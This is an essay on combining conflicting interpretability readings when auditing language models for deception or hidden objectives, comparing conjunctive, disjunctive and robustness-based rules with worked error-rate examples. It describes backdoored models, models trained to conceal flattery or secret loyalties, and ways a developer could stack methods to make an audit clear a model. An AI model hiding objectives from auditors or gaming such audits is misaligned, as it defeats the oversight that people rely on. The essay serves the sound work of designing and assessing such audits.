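# Safety and audit conclusions when decompositions of a model disagree

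## How two readings of one model can disagree

A large language model is a neural network that turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those numbers through many layers, and predicts the next piece of text. Its developers design the training procedure, but they do not write the rules that the network ends up following, and they mostly do not know them. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out those rules from the numbers inside the network. Much of the interest in it comes from safety. A model could behave well in every test its developers run and still have a tendency to deceive, and researchers hope to find signs of that tendency inside the network.

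Different methods of decomposing the same model can disagree about what it contains. One may indicate that a concept such as deception is present while another detects nothing. An auditor who has to sign off on the model then needs a rule for drawing a conclusion from conflicting results. The auditor could require every method to agree, act on any single detection, or give most weight to findings that persist across methods with different weaknesses. Which rule is sensible depends largely on why the methods disagree.

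### Activations, and why neurons are hard to read

The numbers inside the network are its activations. A language model processes text in tokens (words or fragments of words), and for each token it keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream. Each layer reads this list and adds something to it, so the list at any layer equals the starting list plus everything the layers so far have added. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that this makes the network easier to study. One activation, the list for one token at one layer, can be pictured as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers.

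Early researchers analyzed activations one number, or neuron, at a time and found that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated things. A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction. Under this hypothesis, the directions are nearly at right angles, which works as long as only a few concepts are active at once, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large models, since polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with more dimensions than they need. If the hypothesis is right, the units to look for are directions. A decomposition expresses activations as a combination of simpler parts such as these.

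### Three ways to get a reading

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a decomposition from examples. Its encoder converts an activation h into a much longer list z in which most entries are zero. Its decoder multiplies each nonzero entry by a direction of its own and adds up the results to get ĥ, an approximation of h. Training minimises the following quantity, averaged over a large collection of activations:

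‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity in z and is weighted by λ. The learned directions form a dictionary, and each entry is a feature. (Barez and colleagues use "feature" more broadly, for any structure in activation space that predicts a concept and influences its expression.) SAE training doesn't specify which concepts to find. Researchers or other language models label each feature afterwards by looking at the text that activates it most. To get a reading on deception, an auditor searches the labels for a matching feature and checks whether it is active on the text in question.

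A linear probe starts with a concept that someone has already chosen. Researchers collect text with and without the concept, record the activations, and fit a direction that separates the two groups. The score for a new activation is its projection onto that direction. Sometimes subtracting one group's average activation from the other's is enough to find the direction. Barez and colleagues describe a test by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model with a backdoor, which behaved normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and followed a harmful policy when it gave 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues built the probe by contrasting prompts in which the assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. Given one triggered and one untriggered input at random, the probe would score the triggered one higher more than 99% of the time. A result like this shows that the information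 can be recovered from the activations, but not that the model uses it.

An activation verbalizer is a language model that takes in an activation and produces a description in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one together with a second model, the reconstructor. The verbalizer turns an activation h into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation ĥ. The pair is a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. Training reduces the same error as before, ‖h − ĥ‖², by rewarding descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover the original. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect recovery, the NLAs that the team evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8. The training objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable.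 To get readable text, the team first trains both models on short descriptions written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was instructed to imagine what a language model would be processing internally as it read a given passage. A penalty on drift then helps keep the text readable during later training.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between breaking a network into components to see what each one does, as SAEs do, and starting from a concept to look for whatever in the network matches it, as probes do. A verbalizer describes an activation as a whole, so strictly speaking, neither it nor a probe decomposes anything. Auditors still compare the results of all these methods because they bear on whether a given concept is in the model, and because one result can serve as a check on another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues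 compared their NLA's descriptions with SAE features and found generally strong agreement, although the descriptions were often more specific than the features and so hard to match precisely. A neutral term for any method's result is a "reading", meaning what the method indicates about one concept in one model, whether present, absent or unclear.

All of these readings come from observation. Researchers can also intervene by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs, or suppressing it, to see whether behaviour changes. If adding a supposed "refusal" direction makes a model turn down harmless requests, the direction has some influence on refusal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took an NLA description of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as it was about to rhyme on "rabbit", changed the rabbit references to mouse ones, converted both versions back into activations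 and steered with the difference. The model switched to rhymes such as "mouse" and "house" only about half the time. Even successful steering is limited evidence because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a steering vector can affect several features at once or produce the expected behaviour through an unintended mechanism.

### What an audit claims

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment auditing as "investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviors". Much of this work is ordinary conversation with the model, and auditors can also examine its internals. AuditBench is a large planted-concept test, in which researchers train a known concept or objective into a model and measure how often a method finds it. The team built 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, trained them not to admit to it, and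 had an AI agent investigate them.

With chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. A tool that generated many varied text-completion prompts raised this to 58.0%. SAEs added little, and steering the models toward honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%. These are success rates for whole investigations, so a low rate can mean that the agent misused a good tool. They still show how much an audit's outcome can depend on the auditor's tools when the model stays the same.

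An audit can end in a positive claim, that a concept or objective is present ("this model represents deception"), or a negative claim, that one is absent or was not found ("no hidden objective found"). A single well-checked detection, in one layer and on one text, can support a positive claim. To support a claim of absence, an auditor would have to examine every layer, every input and every form the concept might take, which no current method does. "Not found" is weaker than "absent", but a hurried reader of an audit report may well take it to mean "absent".

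### Four sources of disagreement

**Coverage gaps.** Sometimes the model uses a concept that the decomposition has no feature for. For example, an SAE trained on encyclopedia articles might have no feature for flattering the user, while a probe fitted to flattering replies detects it easily. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on general pretraining text mostly lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts had them. An SAE can also have too few features. It is hard to tell from an SAE's list of features how much it leaves out, but researchers got a sense of the scale by replacing activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature SAE. The model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

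The other methods have gaps too. A probe detects only what someone thought to label. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information in activations, such as the trigger for a backdoor, cannot be put into words. If so, a verbalizer would miss it.

Two dictionaries of the same model can divide the same concepts differently. For example, one has a single feature for deception, while a larger one has separate features for bluffing, white lies and fraud, and none labeled "deception". Researchers call this feature splitting, and it is common as dictionaries grow. An auditor who searches by label would record deception as present in the first dictionary and absent from the second. Retraining a dictionary of the same size from a different random start can also change many of its features.

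Neither dictionary is obviously wrong. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that splitting looks like a defect only if one assumes that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study the same animal as organs, cells and molecules without asking which description is the real one, and a dictionary that is good for detecting deception may be poor for another purpose. A related effect, feature absorption, is harder to excuse. It occurs when a general feature fails to activate on cases that a more specific feature has taken over. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words starting with S that stays off for the word "short" because a separate "short" feature activates instead. An auditor who relied on the general feature would wrongly conclude that the property it tracks was absent.

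**False readings.** A method can also indicate a concept that is not there. For example, a probe for lying can score an honest sentence highly because it contains the word "not", as most of the lies in the probe's training set did. Verbalizers are the most prone to this error. Given a text about Korean historical records, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false statements about the input at a substantial rate, and further training did not reduce the rate. Broad themes were more reliable than details. Because a verbalizer is a full language model, it could infer things that the activation does not contain. SAEs and probes perform much simpler operations, so they presumably have less capacity to do this.

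The results of a decomposition can mislead, especially once a person has named a direction. Sharkey and colleagues describe a study in which human annotators gave very different meanings to the same directions in a model, depending on which set of texts the examples came from.

Two auditors could agree on every measurement and still give opposite readings, because "the model represents X" has no settled meaning. Suppose a direction becomes active whenever a model writes something false, but removing it doesn't change the model's behaviour. One auditor might say the model represents falsehood because the information is there, while another might say it doesn't because the model seems not to use that information.

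Philosophers have worked on a version of this problem for decades. Williams and colleagues separate the vehicle of a representation (here, the direction) from its content (what the direction stands for), and note that what fixes the content is still an open question. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) uses what philosophers call Fodor's disjunction problem to explain why knowing what causes an internal state isn't enough to determine what it represents. If a direction responds to both lies and fiction, it might represent lying and misfire on fiction, or it might represent untrue statements of any kind and never misfire. The usual remedy is to ask what function the state serves in the larger system, which means studying what the rest of the network does with the direction instead of what activates it.

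Agreement between two methods does not settle what a model represents, either. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) describes an experiment that found internal structure that predicts how a model treats coherent and incoherent sentences. A sparse autoencoder provided a second description, in which a few features tracked the human labels. The paper still does not conclude that the model represents impossibility. That would take further evidence that the structure extends to new rule systems, holds up across domains and models, and plays a causal part in the model's judgments.

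Coverage gaps and false readings are errors of a method, which a bigger dictionary, better training text or a planted-concept test could in principle expose. When the disagreement is over what "represents" means, there may be no fact about the model for the methods to get wrong. Auditors can reduce this problem by choosing a definition in advance, for instance that a probe must recover the concept on new text, or that steering must change a named behaviour. Differences in how dictionaries divide a concept fall between these two cases, because absorption is close to plain error while splitting may not be an error at all.

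Whatever causes the disagreement, the auditor sees only that one method indicates the concept and another does not. Sharkey and colleagues hold that when two ways of describing a component conflict, the hypothesis has failed and researchers should go back a step. This rule helps guard against false readings, but when the cause is a coverage gap, it would throw out a correct detection because the second tool had no feature for the concept.

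## Requiring every decomposition to agree, or only one

Under the conjunctive rule, an auditor reports a concept as present only if every decomposition examined shows it. An auditor who drops a finding whenever a second tool fails to confirm it follows a version of this rule. Under the disjunctive rule, one decomposition that shows the concept is enough. The names come from logic, where a conjunction joins statements with "and" and a disjunction joins them with "or".

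Doctors face the same choice when they have several imperfect tests for one disease. The conjunctive rule is also called "believe-the-negative" and the disjunctive rule "believe-the-positive" (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025, *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*). Researchers used both rules during the COVID-19 pandemic to estimate how many people had been infected. A nationwide study in Slovenia counted a person as positive only if both of two tests were positive, while a study in Santiago, Chile, required only one positive result out of four tests.

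### Strict about presence, lax about absence

Suppose an auditor has three decompositions, and let P₁, P₂ and P₃ stand for the statements that each one shows the concept. The auditor reports the concept under the conjunctive rule when "P₁ and P₂ and P₃" is true, and under the disjunctive rule when "P₁ or P₂ or P₃" is true. De Morgan's laws, two basic rules of logic, give the opposite of each combination:

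not (P₁ and P₂ and P₃) = (not P₁) or (not P₂) or (not P₃)

not (P₁ or P₂ or P₃) = (not P₁) and (not P₂) and (not P₃)

Under the conjunctive rule, a single decomposition that does not show the concept is enough to prevent a positive finding, whereas under the disjunctive rule all of them must fail to show it. A rule that makes it harder to conclude that the concept is present therefore makes it easier to conclude that it is absent, and vice versa.

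It is misleading to call either rule cautious without saying which error it guards against. A safety audit often informs a release decision, and the finding that supports release is that the model does not represent deception. Under the conjunctive rule, a developer reports that a model represents deception only if every method agrees, so a coverage gap in one method is enough to produce the finding that supports release.

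The auditor also needs to decide how to treat unclear readings. If "unclear" counts as "not shown", the disjunctive rule would clear a model with three unclear readings, without any evidence of absence. A safer version would clear the model only if every reading is "absent", and leave the case open otherwise.

### Three decompositions and one hidden objective

A worked example shows how much the two rules differ. Suppose 10% of the models an auditor examines have a hidden objective. The auditor has three decompositions, each of which detects the objective in 60% of the models that have one and gives a false alarm on 5% of those that don't. Their errors are independent, so among models with a hidden objective, a miss by one decomposition doesn't change the chance that another misses, and the same holds for false alarms among models without one. These figures are illustrative, and real ones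 would have to come from planted-concept tests like the one Sheshadri and colleagues built.

Under the disjunctive rule, the auditor misses a real objective only if all three decompositions miss it. This happens with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, so the detection rate is 93.6%. The rule also produces more false alarms. A model without an objective is cleared only if none of the three decompositions flags it, which happens 0.95³ = 85.7% of the time, so the auditor wrongly flags 14.3% of such models.

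Under the conjunctive rule, all three must detect the objective, which happens only 21.6% of the time (0.6³). The false alarm rate falls to 0.0125% (0.05³), or about one model in 8,000, because three independent errors would have to coincide.

An auditor who clears a model wants to know how likely it is to have an objective anyway. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have an objective. Under the disjunctive rule, the auditor clears about 778 models, of which about 6 have an objective, so a cleared model has a 0.8% chance of having one. Under the conjunctive rule, the auditor clears about 978 models, of which 78 have an objective, so the chance is 8.0%, not much lower than the 10% before the audit. The table also includes a majority rule, under which two of the three decompositions must agree, and a single decomposition for comparison.

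| Rule | Real objectives detected | False alarms | Chance of an objective after a flag | Chance of an objective after a clear result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of three (disjunctive) | 93.6% | 14.3% | 42% | 0.8% |
| At least two of three | 64.8% | 0.7% | 91% | 3.8% |
| All three (conjunctive) | 21.6% | 0.0125% | 99.5% | 8.0% |
| One decomposition alone | 60% | 5% | 57% | 4.5% |

A flag under the conjunctive rule is close to conclusive, while a flag under the disjunctive rule is more likely to be wrong than right. A clear result is stronger evidence under the disjunctive rule. Böttcher and colleagues prove that, for any two independent tests that do better than guessing, a positive result is at least as strong evidence under the conjunctive rule as under the disjunctive rule, and a negative result is at least as strong under the disjunctive rule.

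The conjunctive rule also takes less work, since the auditor can stop at the first decomposition that does not show the objective. With these figures, the auditor would examine 1.1 decompositions per model on average, against 2.7 under the disjunctive rule, where the auditor can stop early only after a detection. About nine in ten clear results under the conjunctive rule would then be based on a single decomposition.

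### Methods that miss the same things

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Böttcher and Felder (2025) make the same assumption in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, and explain that it is common in medicine because it simplifies the mathematics and manufacturers usually report on each test separately. But it is often wrong, and Newman and Kohn (2018) write in their textbook chapter *Multiple tests and multivariable decision rules* that departures from independence are "probably the rule rather than the exception". In interpretability, it could clearly fail if, for example, three SAEs trained on the same text all lacked a feature for the same concept.

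Suppose that 30% of real objectives are of a kind that none of the three decompositions can detect. Each still finds 60% of objectives overall, so it must find six in seven of the remainder. Testing the decompositions one at a time would give the same results as before. But the disjunctive rule now detects only 0.7 × (1 − (1/7)³) = 69.8% of objectives, instead of 93.6%. The chance that a cleared model has an objective rises from 0.8% to 3.8%, not much better than the 4.5% for one decomposition alone.

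Detection under the conjunctive rule rises from 21.6% to 44.1%, because methods that fail together also succeed together. The same pattern holds for medical tests. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, explain that among people who have the disease, the disjunctive rule catches more cases when the tests' results are negatively correlated, and the conjunctive rule catches more when they are positively correlated.

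Whether a disagreement raises or lowers an auditor's suspicion also depends on how the methods' errors are related. Suppose one decomposition shows an objective and the other two do not. With independent methods, the chance that the model has one is 19%, almost double the starting figure. With the blind spot, it is 2.9%, which is lower than the 3.8% when no decomposition shows one. An objective outside the blind spot would usually show up in at least two decompositions, so a lone detection is probably a false alarm, assuming that false alarms are still independent.

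For two methods with miss rates m₁ and m₂, the chance that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. The first term is the overlap to expect from independent methods, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula to study the opposite error, in which two methods both accept the same false claim. They fitted linear probes for truth to 15 open-weight models. Pairs of probes in different models both accepted a false claim 9.1% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the models' written answers. The probes did better because they were more accurate. Their errors were no more independent, with a correlation of 0.28 against 0.25 for the written answers, and correlation accounted for about half of the shared errors. If two decompositions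 that each miss 40% of objectives had a correlation of 0.28, they would both miss 22.7% instead of 16%.

Those probes were in different models. Several methods applied to one model's activations could easily have more in common, since anything unusual about how that model stores a concept would affect all of them.

Shin (2026), in *Exposure is not manifestation*, reports results for both rules in detecting flattery, encouragement of emotional dependence and made-up memories in 720 chatbot replies. One method was a classifier that used the activations of a small auditing model as it processed each reply, and the other was a frontier language model acting as a judge. The judge alone caught 71.6% of the bad replies and gave false alarms on 0.4% of the others. Flagging a reply when either method did so raised detection to 88.0% and false alarms to 25.3%. Requiring both methods to flag it lowered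 detection to 50.7% and eliminated false alarms.

Given their individual rates, two independent methods would have detected 90.6% of cases under the disjunctive rule and 48.0% under the conjunctive rule. The actual rate was slightly lower for the disjunctive rule and slightly higher for the conjunctive rule, as expected if the methods tended to miss some of the same cases. Shin reports a weak positive association between their errors. However, another AI judge supplied the answers treated as correct, so the frontier judge's performance may partly reflect agreement between two similar judges.

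### How low the remaining chance has to be

Whether 0.8% or 3.8% is low enough depends on what happens if the auditor is wrong. Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) gives the classic argument for this. No evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want much more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

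Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. *Gatekeeping* (2026) quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas's comparison between hospitals and courts. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to miss as few heart attacks as possible, while a court accepts that some guilty people will go free to convict as few innocent people as possible. An auditor deciding whether a model is safe to release is more like the emergency room. A regulator deciding whether to publicly accuse a company of building a deceptive model is closer to the court, and might reasonably prefer the conjunctive rule, which requires every decomposition to agree.

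The auditor can calculate the threshold for clearing a model from how bad each mistake would be. Suppose clearing a model with a hidden objective is 100 times as bad as flagging a harmless one. If the probability of a hidden objective is p, clearing the model has an expected loss of 100p and flagging it has an expected loss of 1 − p. Clearing is the better choice only if 100p is less than 1 − p, so p must be below 1/101, or just under 1%. Böttcher and Felder use the same reasoning to decide when to treat a patient.

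With independent methods, the disjunctive rule passes this test because the chance of an objective after a clear result is 0.8%, or 1 in 122. No other rule in the table comes close. With the 30% blind spot, the disjunctive rule fails too, at 1 in 27. No combination of readings from these three decompositions would then bring the chance below 1 in 101, so the auditor would need another kind of evidence to clear the model.

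Even the pass is narrow. It would become a fail if the auditor had started from a 12% chance of an objective instead of 10%, or if the blind spot covered just over 2% of objectives. Nobody currently knows either figure nearly that precisely for a real frontier model, so I'd read the 0.8% as the best case.

The best rule can depend on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. With independent methods and the other figures unchanged, the majority rule has the lowest expected loss if the two mistakes are equally bad. The disjunctive rule becomes the best of the three once a miss is more than about four times as bad as a false alarm, and the conjunctive rule only if a false alarm is about seven times as bad as a miss. Böttcher and Felder likewise found that the best rule depended on both the starting probability and the losses assigned to mistakes in all three of their applications (prostate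 cancer, colorectal cancer and coronary artery disease).

The same threshold applies to ordinary behavioural testing. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) also treats a miss as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. An evaluator would need a sample of at least 915 to clear a model of a harm that occurs at a rate of 1%, and at least 92,097 for a harm that occurs at a rate of 0.01%. The paper considers the larger sample out of reach of existing practice.

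One objection is that the auditor should report the probability and let someone else decide what to do about it. Rudner answered that stating a probability already means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, thinks critics were right to attack Rudner's argument, but defends its conclusion with a stronger version of the argument, based partly on the difference between private and public decisions.

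*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) makes a more practical point for auditors, that judgments about which errors to risk come in long before the final verdict. Douglas's example is a 1978 study of whether dioxins cause cancer in rats. Pathologists examined the same liver slides on three occasions and counted different numbers of tumours. On the third occasion, seven experts could not readily agree and settled the classifications by majority vote. Classifying every borderline slide as cancer rather than as harmless will produce more false alarms and fewer misses.

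An auditor makes similar choices when deciding how high a probe's score must be to count as a detection, or whether a feature labelled "persuasion" is close enough to deception. These choices help determine the 60% and the 5% in the example, so much of the trade-off between misses and false alarms is set before anyone applies a rule for combining the readings.

### Choosing decompositions to get the desired answer

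Both rules leave the list of decompositions open, and anyone who controls the list can influence the result. If the disjunctive rule used 20 independent decompositions instead of three, each still with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm on a harmless model would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A flag would then raise the chance of an objective only from 10% to about 15%. Someone who wanted to raise the alarm about a model could keep training dictionaries of different sizes until one appeared to show deception. The high false-alarm rate would also make a genuine alarm easier to dismiss, because a critic could correctly point out that most models would fail the same audit.

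The auditor can compensate by demanding stronger evidence from each decomposition. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% with 20 decompositions, each one would need a rate of about 0.26%. But with a stricter standard, the auditor detects fewer real objectives from each decomposition, which offsets some of the benefit of having 20.

Under the conjunctive rule, adding a single decomposition can spoil the audit. Suppose a developer adds a fourth decomposition that indicates a hidden objective in 5% of models at random, whether or not they have one. This decomposition provides no information, but adding it lowers the detection rate from 21.6% to 1.1%. The chance that a model has an objective after a clear result is then 9.9%, practically the same as before the audit. Whoever writes the audit report could still truthfully state that the developer used four methods and that the methods did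 not agree on a hidden objective. A developer might also weaken the audit unintentionally, by adding a dictionary that has no feature for the relevant concept.

Near-copies can distort either rule. If ten dictionaries are almost identical, a clear result from all ten provides little more evidence than a clear result from one, though it appears much stronger. Under the conjunctive rule, a single false alarm could be repeated across all ten and look like unanimous agreement.

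The value of an extra method depends on which cases it gets wrong. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) combined a monitor based on SAE features with a simple handwritten rule, on a task that required identifying which person in a sentence was receiving something. Flagging a case when either monitor flagged it was no better than using the SAE monitor alone. The paper concludes that flagging when either monitor does helps if the monitors miss different cases, and that requiring both to flag helps if they give false alarms on different cases. An auditor can't tell which of these applies from the number of methods, but can at least choose the methods and the combination rule before seeing any readings, so that neither is picked for its results.

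### When no decomposition is the correct one

The discussion so far has assumed that when decompositions disagree, at least one is wrong. But if a network has no single true decomposition, as Williams and colleagues argue, two decompositions could disagree without either being wrong. The two rules would then be proposals about what it takes for "this model represents deception" to be true.

Philosophers have developed very similar proposals for vague words. A man who is 1.90 metres tall is tall and a man who is 1.65 metres is not, but at 1.75 metres it is unclear, and measuring him more carefully won't help. Any exact cut-off would be a stipulation. In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, Fine (1975) suggested considering every acceptable way of making the word precise. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. This view is called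 supervaluationism.

Each acceptable decomposition of a model is one way of making "represents deception" precise. The claim that the model represents deception is true if every decomposition shows the concept, as under the conjunctive rule, and false only if none does. If the decompositions disagree, the claim is indeterminate, whereas an auditor following the conjunctive rule would clear the model.

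An indeterminate verdict should not reassure anyone. If the auditor in the worked example used these three verdicts, about 200 of the 1,000 models would be indeterminate, and more than a third of those would have a hidden objective.

An auditor may still be able to say something definite about an indeterminate case. Fine's example is a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indeterminate, but "the blob is pink or red" is true wherever one draws the line. Similarly, one dictionary might have a feature that fits lying best, while another divides the same activity differently and has one that fits fiction. "The model represents lying" would be indeterminate, but "the model represents lying or fiction" would be true under both dictionaries.

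The disjunctive rule, which requires only one decomposition to agree, corresponds to subvaluationism, a view the philosopher Dominic Hyde proposed in 1997. On this view, a sentence is true if it is true on at least one acceptable way of making it precise. Odrowąż-Sypniewska (1999), in *Heaps and Gluts*, explains that a borderline sentence is then both true and false. Under this rule, if one decomposition shows deception and another does not, "the model represents deception" and its negation are both true, but their conjunction is not, because no single decomposition supports both.

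More generally, under the disjunctive rule, "A" can hold and "B" can hold while "A and B" does not. Suppose one decomposition shows that the model represents what the user believes, but has nothing that corresponds to the model's own answer being false. A second decomposition shows that the model represents its answer as false, but has nothing about the user's beliefs. The auditor can report each finding separately. Together, the findings suggest that the model may be lying, since it seems to represent both that its answer is false and whether the user believes it, but neither decomposition shows both.

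If the two decompositions are fallible detectors of the same facts, combining their findings makes more sense, because the model could well have both representations even though each method found only one. This still requires care, because both findings have to be right. In the worked example, a flag under the disjunctive rule is right 42% of the time, so if two such flags concern unrelated concepts, the chance that both are right is about 18%.

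Both philosophical views have problems. Odrowąż-Sypniewska argues that subvaluationism works only if vagueness is a kind of ambiguity, as though "tall" had many separate meanings, and finds this implausible. Fine has since proposed a different approach to vagueness. The most serious difficulty for auditing is that both views depend on which ways of making a word precise are acceptable, and the line between acceptable and unacceptable ways may also be unclear.

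The result again depends on who controls the list, this time of decompositions. If every dictionary counts as acceptable, a developer can turn "present" into "indeterminate" by training one bad dictionary. Auditors would need a standard for excluding it, and they could start with coverage gaps. A dictionary with no features for anything like deception provides no boundary around deception that could conflict with another dictionary's, so it gives the auditor no reason to call the claim indeterminate.

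## Agreement between methods that fail for different reasons

An auditor who follows the conjunctive or disjunctive rule counts readings without considering what could have made each one wrong. Under the robustness rule, the auditor reaches a degree of belief instead of a verdict. The auditor believes a finding to the degree that it persists across methods whose errors have different causes, and looks for an explanation when one method gives a different reading. Three matching readings from such methods can count for more than ten from methods that fail for the same reason.

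Scientists often reason this way. *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (Stegenga, 2009) gives an example from the philosopher Ian Hacking. Biologists who see the same structure in a cell through several types of microscope have more reason to think it is real, because different types of microscope are unlikely to produce the same false image.

### Independent lies

The idea comes from population biology. Mathematical models of evolving populations need false assumptions to keep the equations manageable, so a biologist can't easily tell whether a result comes from the biology or from a simplification. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but make different simplifications. If the models still give similar results, those results probably don't depend on the simplifications.

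One of Levins's examples is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. Three models supported this claim. The first had two distinct habitats, the second had a continuous range of habitats, and the third added simple genetics.

Levins also gave an example of agreement that meant little. A standard growth equation implies that populations with a higher growth rate are smaller on average, and another biologist had derived the same result from equations for many predators and prey. The two models agreed because they shared a questionable assumption, that raising the growth rate also makes an oversized population crash faster. This was never part of what biologists meant by a growth rate. Adding a term for outside predators to the standard equation could reverse the result.

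Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that agreement among models proves very little. If one of the models is known to be true, whatever they all imply is true. If all of them are false, their agreement does not make the shared result true. If nobody knows whether any of them is true, the result remains unproven. Levins had said that the models were all "lies", so the case where all of them are false seems to be the relevant one.

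Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that a useful model is partly true and partly false, and that the aim is to find out what follows from the true part. Let C be the core that all the models share, V₁, V₂ and so on the parts that vary, and R the result. If C and V₁ together imply R, and so do C and V₂, and so on down the list, then

C and (V₁ or V₂ or V₃ or …) implies R

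If the list covers every possibility, one of the V's must be true, and C alone implies R. Real lists are rarely complete, but the wider the range they cover, the more confident a biologist can be that R depends on the core. Establishing whether the core is true still requires observation.

The philosopher Michael Weisberg described the procedure in similar terms in 2006. The researcher finds a result that several models share and the structure that produces it, then claims that if a real system has this structure, it will show the result, other things being equal. Finally, the researcher looks for conditions under which the claim fails.

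I think Levins's reply succeeds for biology, but it exposes a problem for auditors, because methods for examining a language model also share a core. They read the same network, often at the same layer and on the same transcripts. Suppose an SAE, a probe and a verbalizer all indicate deception on a set of transcripts in which the dishonest replies also happen to be the longest. Their agreement is good evidence that the result doesn't come from the SAE's sparsity penalty or the probe's training examples, but it doesn't help rule out that all three are responding to length.

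### Twelve models with the same bias

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, extended Levins's idea to measurements, experiments and theories. His version has four steps: use a variety of independent methods, look for what stays the same across them, find out how far and under what conditions it stays the same, and explain any relevant failures. The fourth step matters most to an auditor with conflicting readings, but it is easy to skip.

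Wimsatt's case for using several methods, like the error rates in the earlier worked example, depends on the methods failing independently. He warned that wrongly assuming independence leads to "illusory robustness", which can go undetected for a long time.

Wimsatt's main example is group selection, the idea that evolution can favour traits because they help a group survive, even at a cost to individuals. Almost all mathematical models of group selection implied that it would rarely matter in nature. The biologist Michael Wade tested it on laboratory populations of flour beetles and found a strong effect, which could overwhelm selection on individuals. This result led Wade to examine twelve of the models, and he found that the same five unrealistic assumptions recurred. Each assumption made group selection look weaker. Every model included at least three of them, and five models included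 all five.

Not all of the modelers opposed group selection, so a shared agenda can't explain the pattern. Wimsatt blames habits of simplification that biologists shared, especially thinking of a group as just a collection of individuals. So the models were not independent, even though they had different authors and equations.

Interpretability researchers could share habits in the same way. If one language model labels an SAE's features, writes the examples for a probe and supplies the descriptions on which a verbalizer first trains, the way that model describes deception affects all three methods. Stegenga also cites the philosopher William Bechtel's point that scientists often calibrate a new technique against an older one, so later agreement between the two partly results from the calibration. If researchers tuned a verbalizer until its descriptions matched an SAE's features, agreement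 between the two on deception would give an auditor weaker evidence than it appeared to.

In *When Climate Models Agree*, Parker (2011) considered several arguments for trusting predictions on which current climate models agree. Parker concluded that none of them justified inferring, from agreement alone, that an interesting hypothesis about future climate change was likely to be true.

### How much ten readings are worth

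An auditor can estimate how much correlated errors reduce the value of extra methods. Suppose n methods each give a score for the same concept. Their errors have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two methods have correlation r. The error in the average score then has variance

σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For k independent methods, the variance would be σ²/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the effective number of methods, meaning the number of independent ones that would do equally well:

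k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten readings with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to 10/8.2, or about 1.2, independent readings. Adding more readings hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, which gives a limit of 1.25 here.

| Correlation between errors | Three readings are worth | Ten readings are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | none |
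| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| 0.28 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 between truth probes in different models. At that correlation, any number of probes would provide less evidence than four independent ones.

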